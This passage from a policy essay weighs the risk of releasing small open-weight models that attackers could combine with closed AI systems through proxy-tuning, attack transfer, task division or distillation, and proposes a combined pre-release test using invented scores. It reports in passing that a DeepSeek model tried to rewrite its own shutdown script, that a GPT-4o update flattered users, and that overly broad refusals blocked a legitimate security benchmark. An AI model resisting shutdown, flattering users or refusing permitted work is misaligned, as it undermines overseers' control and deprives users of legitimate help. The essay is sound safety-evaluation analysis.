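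Stored knowledge seems to behave differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces a test of 1,400 factual questions, some of them very obscure, such as the year a little-known institution opened. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it has to have stored them. Across 100 open models, newer models outscored older ones of the same size by only 0.13 percentage points per month of difference in age, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The Densing Law predicts 1.29 points. Li says this falsifies the law but accepts that the law holds for reasoning and other skills, so the result and the law may not conflict.

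Li's result supports the first premise for harms that require a lot of specialized knowledge. A small model released next year will probably reason better than today's but won't hold many more facts. However, a closed system could supply the missing facts, so evidence that small models lack knowledge is a reason to take combinations of small and closed models more seriously. A small model can also look up some of these facts on the web.

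The premise also depends on which harms count as grave. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Such models can be small enough to run on a home computer, and they work without a closed system. For weapons that could kill many people, the premise is probably still true of general-purpose small models, but developers would have to check it again with each generation.

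### Judging a model by itself

A developer controls only its own model, which is the main practical reason to test that model alone. If people use 50 open models and 20 closed ones, there are 1,000 pairs to test, and each pair can be combined in different ways. A developer could also argue that closed providers should be responsible for what their systems provide.

Jones and colleagues explain why testing models one at a time can look sufficient. The strongest models refuse dangerous requests, and the models that don't refuse are too weak to carry them out, so every release seems safe. Their experiments with pairs of models are the main evidence against this reasoning. They want developers to test combinations as well, and to keep testing them as long as a model is in use, because any new release could create a new risk.

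The number of possible pairs is a weak reason not to test an open-weight model together with closed systems, because its developer could pick two or three of the strongest. Drug companies similarly can't test a new drug with every other drug, so they test it with those that patients are most likely to be taking.

Repeated testing is harder to justify for open models. If a developer discovers a year after release that its model has become dangerous in combination with a new closed system, it can warn people but can't withdraw the model. The test before release is therefore the important one for an open-weight developer. The closed provider has more reason to keep testing because it can still change its service.

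Some developers consider more than the model itself. Thinking Machines holds that a safe release also depends on the surrounding ecosystem. Before releasing Inkling, it considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, its customizability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release. But none of the tests Thinking Machines describes pairs Inkling with a closed system.

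This is the weakest of the four premises because it is a rule about what to count, and the best reason for the rule is convenience. Developers who want to ignore combinations of models have a stronger argument if they can show that the combinations add nothing new.

### Whether a release adds anything new

Thinking Machines relied on this claim when it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models that were at least as strong in dangerous subjects. The claim is even more plausible for small general-purpose models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who wants a compliant model to use alongside a closed system can already choose from many, so withholding one more would mostly hurt honest users.

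The trouble is that a new model may be slightly better than its substitutes, and slight differences are hard to detect. Suppose a test has 100 questions and today's small models answer about half of them correctly. The standard error of a score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A new model that is really 2 points better will often look no better than the last one. After twelve such releases, the best small model is 24 points better than at the start, even though each developer could honestly report no measurable increase.

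The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this gradual escalation "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to slowly boiling a frog. They also point out that accidents, such as harmful medical advice, probably increase with the number of users. A new model that attracts more users could therefore add to these accidents even if it is no more capable than its substitutes.

A comparison with a fixed date would show the total increase, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who keep to a fixed standard could fall behind others with weaker safeguards. Zuckerberg similarly argues that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

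Both sides can cite the release of gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI for comparing the model with "a moving target", under its own framework and without outside oversight. But within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Withholding gpt-oss would have kept that level of ability from the public for only a few weeks. The newer releases also raised the baseline against which the next developer would compare its model.

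A mistaken release is also much harder to correct than a mistaken delay. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to the closed GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people download it more than 3 million times a month. Recalling a model that has good substitutes would change little, but being unable to recall it matters a lot if the developer was wrong about the substitutes. A developer who is unsure about them should therefore test more carefully.

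The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds the moral objection that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting people's lives at risk. It also argues that this reasoning makes it harder for developers to agree on limits. The post directs this second objection at the general policy rather than at individual developers. That seems right, because an industry in which nobody ever has to stop might put many lives at risk, even though one more ordinary 7B model doesn't.

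### What closed providers can block

Closed providers can check customers' identities, monitor for misuse and enforce usage policies, as Casper and colleagues point out. How much this helps depends on the channel:

| Channel | What a provider can do | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning and other guided decoding | Withhold log-probabilities and reject prefilled answers | Less control over wording and no simple confidence scores |
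| Attack transfer | Patch known attacks and improve filters | Some wrongly refused requests |
| Task division | Track requests across accounts and verify identities | Less privacy and more friction |
| Distillation | Hide reasoning, ban accounts and vet customers who ask for advanced science | Agents that are harder to oversee, and restricted access for unvetted scientists |

Providers can largely shut down proxy-tuning and can patch the transferred attacks they know about. Task division and distillation are much harder to stop, because blocking them completely would mean refusing many harmless questions.

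Overly broad refusals already hinder legitimate work. The Next Web reported that they kept SaferAI from finishing its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, and a security team testing its own company's network might well run into the same refusals.

Even a careful provider can protect only its own system. If four of five comparable closed systems withhold log-probabilities, a user can proxy-tune the fifth. Users can also turn to large open-weight models for task division and distillation, so blocking these uses on closed systems helps less as open-weight models catch up.

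OpenAI and Anthropic may not expect to stop large-scale distillation by themselves. They have lobbied the US government for help against it, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). But they have a commercial reason to ask, so the lobbying is only weak evidence of how well they think their own defenses work.

The premise is mostly true for proxy-tuning but mostly false for task division and distillation. For those two channels, the case for light checks therefore has to depend on substitutes being available.

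### What small open models are good for

Stricter checks would delay or prevent some releases of small open models, which have benefits such as privacy. For example, a doctor could use one to summarize patients' records without sending them to an AI company.

Safety research also depends on open weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study the weights directly to discover how shallow models' refusals are. Jones and colleagues needed open models to show that combinations of models are a problem. Large open models also help. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. But a university group can experiment on a small model without a data center.

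Open models also make it easier to compete with the largest companies. Transformer mentions startups, educators and governments that would otherwise lack access to these tools. Thinking Machines worries that expertise in training and running models could become concentrated in a few labs. Meta and Thinking Machines release open models, so they have an interest in this argument, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in warnings about open models.

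Checks could reduce competition if they cost the same for every developer. Thinking Machines could arrange testing by four outside organizations, but a university laboratory releasing a 7B model probably couldn't.

Some small open models work as safeguards. Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into similar classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company can place such a filter in front of any model it offers customers, but the filter doesn't stop people who download a model to misuse it, because they can leave the filter out.

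People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told reporters that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly. The dispute mostly concerns large models such as GLM-5.2, and Papadatos's objection applies less to a small filter or a model that summarizes records.

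### Four imagined releases

The argument works well for a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters that performs about as well as existing models of its size. People who want to combine a small model with a closed system already have equally good ones, so withholding this model would protect almost nobody. A light check is enough, provided it includes a comparison with models from a fixed earlier date. If the new model reasons much better than other 7B models, they are no longer close substitutes for it, and it deserves a more careful look.

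If a developer released the first open model that shares a closed system's vocabulary, no other open model could exactly replace it for proxy-tuning in its original form. In practice, though, the shared vocabulary would add little. It makes no difference if the provider returns no token probabilities, and it isn't needed if the provider returns all of them, because the byte-level method already works without it. It would help mainly when the provider returns probabilities for only a few top tokens and the user wants to rerank them.

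That risk could grow if the provider starts returning more probabilities, since the open model will still be available. The provider should test the two models together before making that change. The open-weight developer can do little to reduce the risk after releasing the model.

Muse Glimmer is, at least in part, a real example of a closed provider releasing a small model of its own. Meta trained it on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. On its own, Glimmer seems to add little biological risk, since the older Gemma 4 31B outscored it on the virology test and two related tests. But Glimmer might be more useful than Gemma for practicing attacks on Spark, because only Glimmer was trained on Spark's data. There is little evidence so far, though, that attacks transfer especially well between models from the same provider.

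A provider that has a closed frontier model and plans to release a small open-weight one can develop attacks on the small model, try them on the closed one and fix the weaknesses it finds before release. Outsiders can't do this as well because they lack the closed model's weights and can't change its safeguards, which is a reason for the provider to test thoroughly rather than run a light check.

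In August, Meta also announced that it would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Once people can download that version, they can fine-tune away its refusals directly, so Glimmer's relationship to Muse Spark will matter much less.

The argument is weakest for a small model trained on specialized scientific data. Li cites estimates that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, or 140 million facts if each takes 100 bits. A general model spreads that capacity over celebrities, geography, programming and other subjects, while a specialized one can use most of it for a single field. General models of this size may know little about a dangerous subject, but that is almost no evidence that a model trained on the subject would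 also know little.

Thinking Machines suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, so developers might be able to keep it out of a model by removing those documents from the training data. Casper and colleagues find some evidence that filtering out whole scientific fields makes models more resistant to later misuse, though one attempt on gpt-oss didn't work. If removing documents can prevent a dangerous ability, then training on them could presumably give that ability even to a small model.

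Substitutes may also be scarce, and closed providers could do little to help. A user might need the closed system only for ordinary programming or data analysis, while the open model supplies the specialized knowledge. This nearly reverses the usual division of work, in which the closed system does the hard part.

The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that most biological AI models are open-source and few have safeguards, but that researchers are still working out how much risk they pose. Some of these models will be valuable for medicine, and a model trained on telescope data would raise none of these concerns. A developer should therefore consider a model's training data as well as its size before choosing a light check.

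## How release rules treat small models, and how a combined test would work

Under most release rules, how thoroughly a model is checked depends on how capable it is alone or how much computing power its training took. A small model gets a light check by either measure. None of the rules below requires testing it together with a closed system.

### What developers check before releasing weights

DeepSeek published its first conditions for withholding weights on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page policy summary. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading models available only through a provider's service. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model with mediocre average scores could still lead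 in one of these fields.

| Tier | Ability in the field | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to that model or better, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of "red lines" (unacceptable risks), mitigations, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | Documented safety margin below the red lines |

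For every model DeepSeek plans to release, the policy also requires the company to run tests without the filters that protect its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because filters can hide a lot of unsafe behavior. ChinaTechNews describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them.

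It is unclear whether the policy is in force. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies other people had saved.

Almost any small model would count as L1, because the strongest open-weight models are much larger. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. If the gap were the same in a dangerous field, a new 27B model could score more than twice as high as today's and still count as L1. That model would be a big improvement for someone with one workstation, who can't run Kimi.

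DeepSeek uses closed models to judge how capable its own model is. None of the news reports on the policy describes a test in which a closed model and DeepSeek's model work together. But the policy requires evaluators to record a model's marginal and cumulative contribution to each risk, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Results from a combined test would fit in that record without any change to the tiers.

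Thinking Machines similarly asked whether releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It said that showing a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, broader misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Both models performed about as well as other open-weight models. Outside testers included FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines describes no test with a closed system.

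Thinking Machines also argues that a model held back today may become less risky as defenses improve. But a model that is already public can become riskier if a stronger closed system makes it more useful to an attacker.

OpenAI went furthest in testing what its model could do after modification. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

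OpenAI's summary mentions no test in which gpt-oss could query a closed system. OpenAI did give the model a web browser for the biology work, so the evaluation already allowed outside help. Letting the model query o3 as well would have been a fairly small extension.

### Where the law draws its lines

The main laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is

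training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from it. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

| Law | Main threshold | Position of the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | about 10²³ operations, from the European Commission's guidelines | Covered, with exemptions if open-source |
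| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 14 times too small |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 139 times too small |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | 139 times too small |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

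The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The criteria include the tools a model has access to, which might include a closed system. This lets regulators act on an unusually dangerous small model, but they would need evidence that nobody is required to collect beforehand.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The distillation experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 10 million tokens. One training pass over them with the 8B model would take 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the original training compute.

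SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release one. The compute a developer later uses to fine-tune the model counts toward that threshold. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A small model is exempt even if a very large company develops it.

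SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk bears on combined use. The definition leaves out information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because another company's AI also gives it. This standard is stricter than DeepSeek's comparison with existing open-weight models.

The definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, but only if the frontier model didn't materially contribute. A closed system that solved the hard but harmless part of an attack arguably did. If so, combined use is a legal concern for the closed system's provider but not for the small model's developer.

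New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original distillation clause would have excluded most small models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the 8B model takes 500,000 chip-hours and costs about $1 million.

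US federal policy has mostly favored open weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them and set no compute limit on their release. An export rule from January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while exempting published weights, but the government rescinded it that May. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state thresholds may not last.

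The government has intervened more forcefully against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like this prevents anyone from combining the stronger, closed model with a small open one, but it also cuts off all the honest customers. No order could disable a small model on people's own machines.

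### Why training compute is a loose proxy for risk

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and it is hard to reach 10²⁶ operations without a lot of money and hardware. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies should write safety frameworks, but it is much less reliable as evidence that a model below the threshold is safe.

The best recent evidence comes from Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below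 10²⁶ by leaving out the later stages of training.

Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. But a reply to backslashN's post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the threshold would still cover the models that matter most.

A fixed threshold also loosens with time. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A developer could then match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, and with about 8 × 10²³ after seven, roughly what the 8B model takes. The real rate may be faster or slower, but any steady improvement eventually brings today's frontier abilities below the threshold. Under the two laws, the European Commission can change its threshold, and California's technology department must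 recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

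However, perplexity misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. This is a serious gap for small models, because much of their recent progress has come from better training in reasoning.

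Compute and perplexity also both describe one model at the end of its training. Neither changes when a stronger closed system comes out, even though what a user can do with the two models together may change a great deal.

### What a combined test would measure

A combined test would measure how much a new small model adds beyond existing ones. The evaluator would try each channel with existing small models, then again with the new one.

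A fair test would run the closed systems with their normal safeguards and the open models with their refusals removed, since that is what a determined user would have. As a control, each model should also attempt the tasks alone, both whole and divided into the same steps. Graders should check whether answers are correct and useful, and the tasks should stay private so that they don't leak into training data.

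The evaluator also has to put equal effort into getting the best out of each model. An evaluator who spends three weeks on the new model and an afternoon on each old one will probably find a difference even if the models are equally good. A developer who wants a dangerous model to look ordinary could put little effort into drawing out what it can do.

Before running any experiments, the evaluator reads each closed service's documentation to check what access the service grants. If none returns enough token probabilities for proxy-tuning, the evaluator can skip that row until a provider changes its interface.

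### An invented 8B release

Suppose a developer wants to release an 8-billion-parameter model trained to work as an agent. An evaluator tests it and the three best existing models of similar size, together with three leading closed systems, on 400 private tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. All the numbers are made up. Each score is the percentage of tasks that the best combination in that row completed correctly.

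| Channel | Access required | Do the closed services grant it? | Best existing small model | New 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | None | Not needed | 14 | 15 |
| Proxy-tuning | Probabilities for every token and control over each step | No | Not run | Not run |
| Choosing among finished answers | Ordinary answers | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| Attack transfer | Ordinary answers | Yes, but filters and monitoring apply | 9 | 9 |
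| Task division | Ordinary answers | Yes, but monitoring applies | 31 | 42 |
| Distillation | A few thousand ordinary answers | Yes, though terms of use may forbid it | 24 | 26 |

The best closed system alone scores 5, because it refuses most of the tasks.

If the developer tested the small models only on their own, the new one would look ordinary, scoring 15 against 14 for the existing models. Combined with the closed system, its best score is 42, compared with 31 for the existing models, so its marginal contribution is 11 points. Its combined uplift is 42 − 15 = 27 points. The difference comes from task division, probably because a model trained as an agent is better at deciding what to ask for and putting the answers together.

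The evaluator then needs to know how much of the 11 points could be chance. The standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n tasks, is about

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With scores of 0.31 and 0.42 and 400 tasks, this is 0.034, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true difference is probably between 4 and 18 points. (Both models attempt the same tasks, so a paired analysis would usually give a narrower range.)

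Suppose the developer committed in advance to releasing the model after a light check only if the whole interval lay below 10 points. The model would pass the test of the small models alone, where the interval ends at about 6, but fail the combined test, where it extends to 18. If the new model had scored 32 in task division, the combined interval would have ended at about 7 and the developer could have released it without further work.

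This kind of rule also discourages weak testing. With only 100 tasks, the interval for two models that both score 31 would reach almost 13 points, over the 10-point limit, and the release would fail. Under a rule that blocks a release only when a difference is statistically significant, a small, noisy test would help the developer pass. The 10-point limit is a judgment about how much added risk is acceptable and can't be derived from statistics.

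Failing the light check doesn't settle whether to release the model. The next comparison is with large open-weight models, which a user can run on rented servers:

- If an existing large model scores 50 alone, anyone able to rent a server can already do better than the new combination. The release mainly helps people limited to one workstation. The developer could reasonably go ahead after warning the closed providers and giving them time to improve their monitoring.
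- If the best existing large model reaches only 30, even with a closed system's help, the new model gives everyone a better option than they had. The developer should then hold back the weights and offer the model through a monitored service while experts check whether the result carries over to more realistic tasks.

The first outcome may be common. In experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B working alone beat Qwen2.5 7B working with GPT-5's help. A critic could fairly object that a combined test of small models will often show that larger ones matter more. But leading closed systems are still well ahead of the best open-weight models, so the second outcome remains possible, and only a test can show which one occurs.

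The evaluator should also include a combination from a fixed earlier date. If the best small model and closed system of January 2025 scored 20 together, existing models have already added 11 points, and this release would double the increase to 22. The developer might still release the model, but couldn't call the change negligible.

### What the test would cost and who could run it

Expert time would probably cost more than computing. If task division takes five requests per task, then 400 tasks, four small models and three closed systems require

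400 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 24,000 requests

At an assumed $0.50 each, these cost $12,000 and produce 4,800 finished answers. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each answer and charges $100 an hour, grading takes 1,200 hours and costs $120,000. Automatic tests can handle most programming tasks, and experts could grade a tenth of the other answers to check an automated grader. That would cut the grading cost to about $12,000 but make the grades somewhat less reliable. Fine-tuning for distillation would cost far less, because one pass over 10 million tokens would take the 8B model about 20 minutes on the same chip as before.

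Large companies can easily afford this, but a university laboratory may not be able to. If one organization kept an up-to-date table for existing models, each new developer would pay only for the last column, a quarter of the total. That comes to $3,000 for requests and $3,000 to $30,000 for grading, plus the cost of the other channels. The developer of an ordinary 7B chatbot could skip most of the testing by first showing that the model is no better than its substitutes at planning, following instructions and using tools.

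An open-weight developer would find it hard to run the test alone, even with enough money. The evaluator's requests would look like an attacker's, and the closed provider might ban the accounts halfway through. The provider would have to agree to let the test continue and record when its monitoring would have stopped a real user. Without that record, the scores would overstate what an attacker can do.

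The closed provider could run the test itself, since it can see its own logs and try out new defenses. But it would then be judging a competitor's product.

An independent evaluator is the better choice. FAR.AI has already done work similar to both parts of the test, evaluating Inkling before its release and testing the safeguards on closed models from Google and xAI. Government institutes could also do it, and might find it easier to get competing companies to cooperate. Whoever runs the test should publish the scores and the access each method required, but share the details of successful methods only with the affected companies.

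### Repeating the test when closed systems improve

Someone would have to rerun at least part of the test whenever a much stronger closed system came out. Suppose the developer releases the 8B model, and a new closed system later raises the 8B model's score in task division from 42 to 50. The best score for a combination with an older small model also rises, from 31 to 45. The 8B model's marginal contribution then falls from 11 points to 5, even though the new closed system has raised the best score available to a user by 8 points.

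Only the closed provider can still act on that second result, for instance by delaying its launch. So it makes sense for the open-weight developer to pay for the test before releasing weights, and for the closed provider to pay each time it launches a stronger system.

gpt-oss shows why testing a model once isn't enough. OpenAI evaluated it in August 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed, so the evaluation couldn't have measured the uplift that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues later found when gpt-oss-120b delegated work to GPT-5.2. A small model could likewise become more useful when a new frontier model is released, even if its own weights stay the same.

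Frequent launches could make full retesting impractical. Anthropic alone released new Claude models in at least six different months of 2026. A provider could instead test task division on a few dozen tasks, using the two or three best small models, and repeat the full test only if the scores rise noticeably.
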